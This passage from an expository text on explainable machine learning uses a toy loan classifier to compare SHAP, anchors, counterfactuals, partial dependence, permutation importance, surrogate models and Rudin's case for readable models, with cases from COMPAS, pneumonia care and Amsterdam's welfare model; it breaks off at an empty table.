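Moving to district A would add 0.2 to the applicant's score, although the attribution shown for "district" is −0.075. An applicant who sees that attribution might reasonably expect to gain only 0.075, for a total of 0.675 and a narrow approval. The attribution is smaller than the effect of moving because it compares the applicant's address with an average address, halfway between outside and inside district A, and because it includes orders in which income is still unknown and district matters less.

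After the move, the attribution for district would rise by only 0.15, to +0.075. The remaining 0.05 would go to income, whose attribution would rise from +0.175 to +0.225 although the applicant's income hadn't changed. Someone deciding what to do should therefore not rely on a SHAP chart for the answer.

The attributions also depend on which output SHAP explains. For the yes-or-no decision, the average approval rate is 0.25 and this applicant gets 0. The attributions are then +0.125 for income, 0 for debt and −0.375 for district. These are closer to what a refused applicant needs to know, since debt does not affect the decision.

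### Anchors

In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replace weights with an if-then rule, partly because the charts from their own method, LIME, don't show where an explanation stops applying. For example, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", so a reader could wrongly expect "not" to count as praise in other reviews. The anchor for the same prediction is the rule that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the classifier almost always predicts a positive opinion. The rule makes no prediction if either word is missing.

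A rule A that holds for the case x is an anchor if

P( f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z ) ≥ τ

where z is a randomly altered copy of x. This probability is the rule's precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.95. The rule's coverage is the share of all altered copies to which it applies. Among rules that are precise enough, the method prefers the one with the widest coverage.

For the refused applicant, with each input again equally likely to be 0 or 1, the search starts with no conditions and tries adding one:

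| Rule | Precision (share refused) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 75% | 100% |
| Steady income | 50% | 50% |
| Low debt | 75% | 50% |
| Outside district A | 100% | 50% |

The anchor is "outside district A". It shows that income and debt make no difference for applicants from outside the district, which LIME and SHAP show less clearly. An anchor is a sufficient reason for a decision, but there may be others. If an applicant from outside the district also lacks a steady income, "no steady income" and "outside district A" are equally good anchors. The search could return only the first, and the applicant would not learn from it that district matters.

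Nobody can compute a rule's precision exactly for a real classifier, and the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions. The search therefore estimates precision from samples and builds rules one condition at a time. A multi-armed bandit algorithm selects which candidate rules to sample next, so that few queries go to rules that are clearly worse. The final rule meets the precision threshold only with high probability.

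Ribeiro and colleagues found some useful and some disturbing anchors. A model of Lending Club loans predicted a bad loan whenever the borrower's credit score was 649 or lower. A model of rearrest had an anchor that included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. A system that answers questions about pictures had the one-word anchor "What" for one photograph of a dog, and it answered "dog" even to "What floor is featured in this picture?"

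The guarantee covers only altered copies like those the method generates. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches in the rule and pasted other pictures over the rest. They concede that the results, which include beagles underwater, are bizarre. High precision on such images is informative about the network, but precision on photographs people take may differ.

### Counterfactual explanations

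Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had the person affected by a decision in mind. They wanted an explanation that someone could use to understand the decision, challenge it or get a better result next time, without having to learn how the model works. Their counterfactual explanations state which values led to the score and which different values would have led to another score, with everything else held constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible. They find it by solving

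min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ the altered one, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises an output that differs from y′, and the second penalises a large change to the input. In practice the method solves for x′ repeatedly while raising λ, until the output is close enough to y′.

For the refused applicant, let f be the yes-or-no decision, y′ be approval and d be the number of changed features. The objective is λ if nothing changes and 1 if the applicant moves to district A, which gets the loan approved. The move is therefore the best answer once λ exceeds 1. No other single change works, because losing the steady income or taking on debt lowers the score. The decision is a better target here than the score, because with a target score of 0.65, the squared term is the same for the applicant's current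 0.60 as for 0.70, which would be approved.

Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation), then adding up the results. A large change in a feature that varies a lot then counts as small, and the search tends to change only a few features. They illustrate the benefit with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With ordinary squared distance, the search barely changed the exam scores and proposed impossible earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the suggested distance, it left earlier grades unchanged. For a black student with an exam score of 28, it reached an average prediction by raising the score to 33.5 and changing the student's race to white.

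This counterfactual is direct evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. But as Wachter and colleagues stress, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race is irrelevant. Similarly, with the loan classifier, an applicant in district A with low debt and no steady income would learn that a steady income is enough, but not that it is enough only in district A.

Despite the paper's title, its search relies on gradients, which outsiders often can't get. But anyone who can query the loan classifier can find a counterfactual without them by trying neighbouring applicants, although this gets slow when there are many features.

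### Changes that a person could make

The nearest input with a better result isn't always useful. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) calls a counterfactual feasible if it is actionable and respects cause and effect. An actionable counterfactual leaves fixed attributes unchanged and changes others only in a possible direction. For example, age can only increase. Recourse is a feasible counterfactual that is also close to the original input and changes few features.

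If the refused applicant can't move, they have no recourse, because the bank approves no one outside district A. A tool that excluded address from its suggestions would have nothing to offer this person, which is itself useful to know. Changing one feature may also change others. If moving meant giving up the job, the applicant's score in district A would be 0.3. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, arguing that accurate ones are hard to build and that simple counterfactuals still help people check their data for errors. That is a good defence for someone contesting a decision, but a weaker one for someone about to spend money on following the advice.

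A counterfactual should also be plausible, meaning that the altered case should look like a real one with a good outcome. In image classification, changes too small for people to notice can make a network assign a picture to a completely different class, probably because the altered picture lies just outside the range of real images. The altered picture is formally a very close counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person. *PAR* (2026) reports that DiCE, a method that searches for several different counterfactuals at once, doesn't explicitly enforce plausibility. Another method requires the altered case to lie within the outer bounds of the known data, but this still allows cases in regions that contain hardly any real people.

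With continuous features such as income, there are usually many counterfactuals. A bank might truthfully tell the same person to earn more, to pay off a debt or to ask for a smaller loan. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several, because the closest one may involve something the person can't change. But someone still has to choose which ones to show, and if the bank chooses, it can leave out any that would embarrass it.

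### Language models that return only text

SHAP works on a language model that classifies borrowers and reports a probability, but many commercial models return only text. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) turn each output into a number. They remove or replace part of the prompt, run the model again and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. A large drop in similarity means the changed part mattered. For some models and tasks, the resulting explanations closely resembled those based on the model's own probabilities.

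Long prompts make the number of queries a problem. *TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates Shapley values for a prompt's tokens (the words or word fragments that a model reads) by sampling from the 2ⁿ possible subsets of n tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with whole sentences and split only the important ones into phrases or words. Their version of LIME changes only a few parts of the text at a time and uses, for example, ten altered prompts per part, whereas ordinary LIME uses thousands regardless of the text's length.

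Language models also often give different answers to the same prompt, so a changed answer may be due to chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a word with one of similar meaning and collect many answers to both prompts. They then test whether answers to the altered prompt differ from the original answers more than the original answers differ from each other. In one request for legal advice, the model was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

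Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a clinical prompt by importance for seven models, all now old, and found little agreement between the rankings. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair was 0.44. The researchers take this as a sign that their method detects real differences between models. The low correlations could also partly reflect noise or the choice of replacement words, and there are no known right answers to check against. In their worked example with the same prompt, none of the five top-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. They interpret this as stability, but too few samples could produce the same result.

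Scores for single words also miss combinations such as "not bad". In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hide random sets of words, fit decision trees to the model's outputs and read the important combinations off the trees. This needs about a tenth as many queries as their earlier method, which took roughly 20,000 for a prompt with 100 parts. However, their experiments on language models used the model's internal scores or the probability of its original answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise needs the model's probabilities for each next token, so neither method works as it stands on a service that returns only text.

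Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* against asking the model for its reasons, although this would take much less computation. They object that the model's explanation comes from the same process the user is trying to check, and that it could be plausible but false. They instead train a separate network on a model's prompts and answers to recognise which prompt sentences go with which answer sentences. After training, the network can explain a new answer without querying the model again. However, it only finds sentences that tend to go together, and never tests whether removing a prompt sentence would have changed this particular answer.

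## Describing the classifier as a whole

SHAP values, anchors and counterfactuals each explain one decision. A regulator, or another lender thinking of buying the loan classifier, needs to know how it treats applicants in general. They might ask how the score responds to district, which features matter most, or whether a short rule would give the same decisions. These questions need different methods, most of which require only a set of applicants and the ability to query the classifier.

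### Partial dependence

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence, which shows how a model's average output changes with one feature. To apply it to district, take every applicant in a dataset, set district to "outside A" for all of them, leave their other features alone and average the scores. Then do the same with "inside A". For a value v and N cases,

PD(v) = (1/N) · Σ f(v, other features of case i)

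where the sum runs over all the cases. With the loan classifier's inputs again independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average score is 0.4 outside district A and 0.5 inside. For a feature with many values, such as income in dollars, an analyst repeats the calculation at many points and joins them into a curve.

District adds either 0.2 or nothing to an applicant's score, so the average rise of 0.1 doesn't describe any applicant. Low debt also raises the average score from 0.4 to 0.5, so the charts for debt and district are identical, although debt never changes a decision. Charts of approval rates would differ, since the rate goes from 0 to 50% with district but stays at 25% whatever the debt.

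Friedman warned that the average is a useful summary only if a feature's effect doesn't depend too strongly on the other features. One remedy is to vary two features together. He did this with a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, and found that neither gallium nor zirconium made much difference when the other was low. In the loan formula, the effect of district similarly depends on income. Without a steady income, the average score is 0.25 both inside and outside the district. With one, it is 0.75 inside and 0.55 outside. But the analyst has to know which pair to plot, and thirty features make 435 pairs.

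### Individual curves

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduces individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots. These draw one curve per case, showing how that case's output would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same. The average of these curves is the partial dependence curve. The loan classifier has four different ICE curves for district. The two for applicants with a steady income rise by 0.2, and the two for applicants without one are flat.

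The average can also hide strong effects that run in opposite directions. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which a feature raised the outcome for about half the cases and lowered it equally steeply for the rest. The fitted model's partial dependence curve was nearly flat, which suggested that the feature didn't matter, but the individual curves formed a clear cross. In a model of Boston house prices, the average curve for the age of the homes was also largely flat, but the individual curves showed that age tended to raise the predicted price in areas where homes had many rooms and lower it elsewhere.

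Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare, so Goldstein and colleagues also subtract each curve's starting value. All the curves then begin at zero, and any spread further along shows that the feature's effect depends on something else. The plot doesn't show what that is, so the analyst has to guess, and can test a guess by colouring the curves by a second feature. Colouring the loan curves by income would separate the flat ones from the rising ones, but in a model with thirty features, finding the right one might take many attempts.

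### Accumulated local effects

Partial dependence and individual curves both query the model about artificial applicants. Suppose a bank's data include income and rent, and people on low incomes mostly pay low rents. The partial dependence at a rent of $4,000 a month then includes scores for people who earn $1,500 a month. The training data contained nobody like this, so the model's scores for them may be arbitrary.

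An analyst could instead average the scores of only those applicants who really pay about $4,000. But these people also earn more, so their average would be high even if the model ignored rent. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems:

1. Divide the range of the feature into intervals, for instance with equal numbers of applicants in each.
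2. For each applicant in an interval, query the model at both ends of the interval, with the other features unchanged, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

If interval k runs from z₍k−1₎ to z₍k₎ and contains n₍k₎ cases, the curve before the shift is

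ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/n₍k₎) · Σᵢ [ f(z₍k₎, other features of case i) − f(z₍k−1₎, other features of case i) ]

where the outer sum runs over the intervals up to v and the inner sum over the cases in interval k. Someone who pays $950 might count once at $900 and once at $1,000, which are both realistic rents for that person. Income is the same in both queries, so it can't produce a difference if the model ignores rent.

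Apley tested this by fitting a large decision tree to 200 simulated cases with two nearly equal features and a known outcome, x₁ + x₂². Partial dependence was much too high at low values of x₁, because it included combinations of low x₁ and high x₂ that were absent from the data and for which the tree predicted poorly. ALE came close to the true straight line for x₁ and the true parabola for x₂. The same happened with neural networks in 50 repetitions. These simulations show that the problem can be serious, but Apley designed them to produce it. On census data for 30,162 people, the two methods gave nearly identical plots of a model that predicted who earned over $50,000.

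ALE was much faster on the census model, taking about nine seconds per feature instead of nine minutes for partial dependence. ALE needs two queries per case however many intervals there are, while partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses ALE with 20 intervals per continuous feature to show how each feature affects predicted risk over time.

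ALE adds nothing for the loan classifier because district has only two values, so one interval contains everyone and the average difference is again 0.1. Like partial dependence, ALE is an average and can hide a joint effect. Apley shows that when a model multiplies two correlated features, the two methods give differently shaped curves for each feature, and he doubts that either curve means much without a plot of both features together.

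### Permutation importance

The curves show how the output responds to a feature, but they don't show how much the model's performance depends on it. Permutation importance measures this by shuffling one feature's values among the cases and checking how much worse the predictions get. The idea comes from Breiman, in *Random Forests*, who used it in 2001 for models made of many decision trees. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a version for any model, which they call model reliance:

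MR = expected error with the feature shuffled / expected error without shuffling

A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. Breiman's approach uses one random shuffle. Fisher and colleagues instead combine each case's value of the feature with the remaining data of every other case, so the result doesn't depend on a single random shuffle.

The loan example has no repayment records, so the decisions after shuffling have to be compared with the bank's original ones. Shuffling gives half the applicants a different district, which changes the decision only for those with a steady income. A quarter of the decisions therefore change, and agreement falls from 100% to 75%. The original error is zero, so the error ratio is undefined, but the fall in agreement can be used instead.

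| Feature | Change in average score | Change on individual curves | Agreement after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.4 | 0.3 or 0.5 | 75% |
| Low debt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100% |
| District A | 0.1 | 0 or 0.2 | 75% |

Shuffling separates debt from district, which partial dependence on the score could not do, but it doesn't show the direction of an effect. The agreement figures would be the same if the bank lent only to steady earners *outside* the district.

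The choice between measuring accuracy and measuring agreement with the classifier's original decisions can matter even more. Suppose that everyone with a steady income repays and nobody else does. The classifier is then right about 75% of applicants, since it wrongly refuses the steady earners outside district A. After the bank shuffles district, the classifier refuses a random half of the steady earners and is still right about 75%. The model reliance on district is therefore 1, although district determines whether a steady earner gets a loan. Agreement with the original decisions is the better measure for finding out what drives them, because a feature that only causes mistakes can look unimportant when the measure is accuracy.

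Retraining the model without a feature shows how well a new model can predict without it. If the bank's data also included postcodes, a new model could be just as accurate without district, but this wouldn't show that the existing model ignores district. Fisher and colleagues stress that comparing the two models doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature.

Shuffling also creates unrealistic cases when features are correlated. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that shuffles a feature only among cases that match on all other features, which measures the information only that feature supplies. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) bases an importance measure on ALE instead, and reports that the ordinary and conditional approaches often give drastically different results.

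Equally accurate models can also rely on different features. Fisher and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest reliance on a feature, or group of features, among all models of a chosen type that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They used this method to study COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting rearrest, without access to it. Using data on 3,373 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, they looked for models that could predict each person's COMPAS score for violent reoffending. Among the models that predicted nearly as well as the reference model, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

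So race and sex seem to add little or a modest amount of information about the score beyond what the other three features provide. This conclusion applies to COMPAS only if at least one of the good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, either directly or through proxies, and outsiders can't check that. Fisher and colleagues also note that prior convictions can themselves be a proxy for race, because police arrest some groups disproportionately. The score could therefore be racially biased even if the figure for race is low.

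### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a readable model trained to imitate the classifier. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an early surrogate method that turns a neural network into a decision tree. It uses the network only to answer queries, so it would work on other kinds of model too.

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split leaves fewer training examples in each branch. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that satisfy all the conditions leading to a branch and labeling them with the network, so that it has at least 1,000 cases whenever it chooses a split. It first expands the branches where a split could most improve fidelity, which are those that many cases reach and where the tree's predictions often differ from the network's. Craven and Shavlik capped the tree at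 15 splits to keep it readable.

They measured fidelity as the share of test cases on which the tree and the network agreed. It ranged from 85.7% on a DNA problem to 95.9% on congressional voting records. On all four datasets, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees trained directly on the data, but less accurate than the networks. At 85.7% fidelity, the tree and the network disagree in about one test case in seven, and the overall figure doesn't show which ones.

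A tree with two questions reproduces every decision of the loan classifier. It approves applicants who have a steady income and live in district A, and refuses everyone else. It leaves out debt, which affects only the classifier's score. A tree with one question would have a fidelity of at most 75%, which a surrogate that refuses everyone would also reach, so a fidelity figure means little without such a baseline.

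### Distill-and-Compare

TREPAN can query the network without limit, but people who audit a proprietary score may have only a table of past cases. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) uses tables that contain both the scores and the real outcomes. It trains one readable model to imitate the scores (the mimic model) and another of the same type to predict the outcomes (the outcome model). Both models add up a separate curve for each feature, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of features, so an auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's for the same feature.

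Suppose repayment depends on income alone. A surrogate of the bank's scores would have a rising curve for district, while the outcome model's curve would be flat. This gap would be evidence that the bank raises applicants' scores for living in district A, which repayment records don't justify. The surrogate alone can't show this because it contains no information about who repaid.

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on scores whose workings were at least partly known. One was a formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives 3 points for one circumstance and 1 point each for two others. The mimic recovered those numbers and gave zero to everything else. The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The researchers gave the mimic 16 features. It used only the eight that the police say they use and left out the other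 eight, which included race and sex.

They then applied the method to COMPAS, using the Broward County records that journalists at ProPublica had obtained through a public records request:

| Feature | COMPAS scores compared with real outcomes |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | Similar effect on risk |
| Age | Similar from 20 to 70, but the scores were too low at 18 and 19 |
| Race | Scores too high for African Americans and too low for white people |
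| Sex | Scores too high for women and too low for men |

Tan and colleagues point out that historical discrimination against African Americans may have affected the outcomes too, so the outcomes are not a neutral standard. Some of the groups were also small, with only 3% of the people between 18 and 20, and 19% women.

A bigger problem is that the mimic didn't imitate COMPAS well. Its typical error was about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and more flexible models did no better. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data barely helped, which suggests that the records lacked features COMPAS uses. Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic and outcome models should tend to make large errors on the same people. For COMPAS they did so slightly but detectably. Tan and colleagues found little or no sign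 of this in the other three scores they examined.

This weakens the finding on race in particular. If COMPAS uses a feature that is missing from the records and correlated with race, that feature's effect could appear in the mimic as an effect of race, much as ethnicity could appear in place of district in an explanation of the loan decisions. Tan and colleagues deliberately include protected attributes to detect bias whether or not the score uses race directly. Their result is therefore evidence that COMPAS scores differed by race in a way the recorded outcomes didn't match, but it can't show how COMPAS produced the difference. It is also compatible with the low reliance that Fisher and colleagues found, because a feature can add little to overall accuracy and still shift the scores of one group.

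## The case for using a readable model instead

Tan and colleagues had to imitate COMPAS because its owner keeps the formula secret, and their imitation was poor. If courts used a model that anyone could read, nobody would need an imitation. Rudin argues that developers should build readable models for all high-stakes decisions rather than try to explain black boxes afterwards.

### Why a simpler explanation is sometimes wrong

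Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. If the second model always matched the black box, people could use it instead. For example, the rule "approve steady earners in district A and refuse everyone else" matches every decision of the loan classifier, so the bank could adopt the rule. If no simple model matches a classifier completely, every simple explanation of it gets some cases wrong. A person reading such an explanation usually can't tell whether their own case is one of them, as with TREPAN's trees.

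This argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against narrower explanations. The counterfactual "You would have got the loan in district A" is exactly true, although it describes only a small part of the classifier. Rudin objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. The most useful one describes the change that would be easiest for the applicant, and the bank doesn't know whether this person would find it easier to save money or get a better-paid job.

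She also argues that black boxes are hard to use well. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and some may not know they need to. With a readable score they could see the omission. COMPAS also requires more than 130 inputs. If each input has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

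### Rule lists and point scores

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that applies decides the case. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ · (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. The loan classifier shows why the search has to consider whole lists. Approving all steady earners gets two of the eight kinds of applicant wrong, and so does approving everyone in district A or refusing everyone. A method that adds one condition at a time might therefore stop before it finds that the two conditions together get every case right.

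Rudin's main example predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rule list that CORELS found had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County. CORELS took less than a minute to find the list and prove that no other list did better on its objective. The first rule explicitly uses sex, a protected attribute, so a defendant's lawyer could see it and object.

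COMPAS is not a very demanding benchmark, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that COMPAS gains no accuracy from its secrecy and its long questionnaire, but it does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning. As evidence for that, Rudin cites other research in which readable models and standard machine learning predicted rearrest about equally well.

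A point score is another kind of readable model. The algorithm RiskSLIM gives each feature a whole number of points between −10 and 10, with a penalty for every feature it uses. One of its scores predicts rearrest within three years from age at release and prior arrests. People aged 18 to 24 get one point, people aged 40 or over lose one, and certain kinds of arrest record add a point each. The risks in the published table follow the formula

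risk = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − score))

so someone released at 20 with no prior arrests scores 1 and has a predicted risk of 50%. At 45, the same person would score −1, with a risk of 11.9%. Doctors have long built such scores by hand, but it is hard to do well. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables before he used RiskSLIM.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also allows some pairs of features:

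log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, fⱼ is the curve for feature j, and fᵢⱼ is a surface for the pair of features i and j, which can be plotted as a coloured map. Log-odds are another way to write a probability, with 0 meaning 50% and −2.2 meaning about 10%. Training builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can take almost any shape.

The loan formula has the same structure, except that its terms add up to a score instead of log-odds. The term for income and district would have its own chart, whereas SHAP had to split that effect between the two features. An additive model's curves and surfaces add up to its exact prediction, while partial dependence plots of a black box only summarise its behaviour.

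### The asthma rule

Caruana and colleagues returned to a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but the team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

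The pattern in the data was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. But the data recorded deaths after treatment, and the team wanted to decide who needed it. A model that relied on the pattern could have led hospitals to send patients with asthma home, where they would have been in much greater danger.

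The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but could not tell what else the networks had learned, for instance about pregnant women, who might also have had especially intensive care. They therefore rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum in which they could change the weight for asthma by hand.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 curves and 10 pairwise terms, and the asthma pattern appeared again. A doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each term averages zero over the training data, so deleting one doesn't shift the average prediction. Removing the asthma feature from the data and retraining would be less reliable, because related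 features such as wheezing could pick up some of its effect.

The charts also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120, which led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates in that range. Apparently hospital staff had recorded all normal rates as zero.

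The additive model didn't sacrifice accuracy, as these AUC figures show:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive, single features | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The asthma case is good evidence that readable models help experts find and correct dangerous patterns. It is weaker evidence against explaining a model from the outside, because a partial dependence plot of the neural network would probably have shown the asthma pattern too. But the team would have had to think of every pattern worth plotting, including combinations of features, and they could not have corrected the network by editing the plotted curve. Even with the readable model, experts had to recognise that the pattern was dangerous and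 decide what should replace it, since the data don't show how patients with asthma would fare without intensive care.

Additive models can also become too large to read. The readmission model in the table used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues examined only three patients and the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. People use feature attributions in much the same way, but here each term's contribution is exact.

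### Many models that fit equally well

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires a black box. Her theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as

R(ε) = { f in F : objective(f) ≤ objective(best model in F) + ε }

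where F is a class of models and the objective is the error on the training data, plus any penalty for complexity. The tolerance ε is typically equivalent to a loss of 1–3% in accuracy.

Limited data often can't identify one best model. Rudin hypothesizes that if many very different models fit almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. A large set of such near-equal models, called a Rashomon set, makes a good simple model more likely but doesn't guarantee one, and finding it may take a lot of computation. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that makes the search much faster for small decision trees and regularly recovers almost all of the near-optimal ones. A bank could then look through these trees for one that doesn't use district.

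The Rashomon set also limits what people can learn from explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the set. Another training run could produce an equally accurate model that works differently. This is also true of readable models, but Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

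### How much accuracy readable models lose

Rudin's claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as income or number of prior offences. For such data, recent comparisons mostly support her. Many of them use the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), an additive model like the one for pneumonia. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, while boosted trees, a neural network and TabICL (a large pretrained model for tables) had AUCs between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, compared with about 19 minutes for TabICL.

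*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares models on 40 datasets. The EBM had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, against 0.9174 and 0.9168 for two popular kinds of boosted trees. But its lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the other 24, the reported averages imply that all three were within about 0.001 of each other. Two more compact readable models trailed these three by 0.006 to 0.014. So the loss of accuracy depends partly on how readable the model has to be. There may be no loss if people can work with a set of curves, but a small one if they need a model short enough to memorise.

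*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) found that additive models without pairwise interactions did worse than boosted trees on real data. It proposes a model that can give a feature different curves in different situations, such as one for district among steady earners and another among everyone else. In classification, this model closed a median of only 31% of the gap with boosted trees.

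Developers also can't count on one readable method to work everywhere. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable classifiers on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. Methods that search for very compact models took significantly longer to train. A developer who finds one readable model inaccurate has therefore not shown that the task needs a black box.

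Rudin adds that comparing models on a fixed dataset misses part of the benefit of readable ones. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. Much larger improvements came from reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and reprocessing it.

### Images, text and unwilling owners

Readable models are harder to use for images and free text, as Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out. For images, Rudin suggests prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on. However, a neural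 network still computes the similarities, so a person can see which two heads it matched, but not necessarily whether it matched them by colour, shape or lighting.

For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* fixes in advance which concepts a model has and how to calculate each concept's contribution to an output. This makes part of the model readable, but different training runs still produce different parameters, and a person can't check the model line by line as they could a rule list.

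Owners may also refuse to replace a black box. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could do the calculation themselves, and many organisations lack analysts who can build a good readable model. Rudin sees policy as the only solution to the commercial problem. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Until such requirements exist, a defendant scored by COMPAS gains little from knowing that a model with three rules is equally accurate.

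A readable model can still use proxies. The loan formula plainly includes district, but a reader has to know who lives there to see that this affects ethnic groups differently. When a model has more features, each only slightly related to a protected attribute, reading it may not be enough to predict which groups it will harm.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, is a good test of this last problem. The city tried hard to make the model fair. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives an account of the joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

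Smart Check was an EBM with 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If an applicant had a high score, investigators could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but the application was not automatically rejected.

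Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the city measured bias by calculating the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In a test without consequences for applicants, this share was 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training cases, which nearly removed the difference between Western and non-Western nationalities, so it went ahead with a live pilot on almost 1,600 applications in 2023.

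| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
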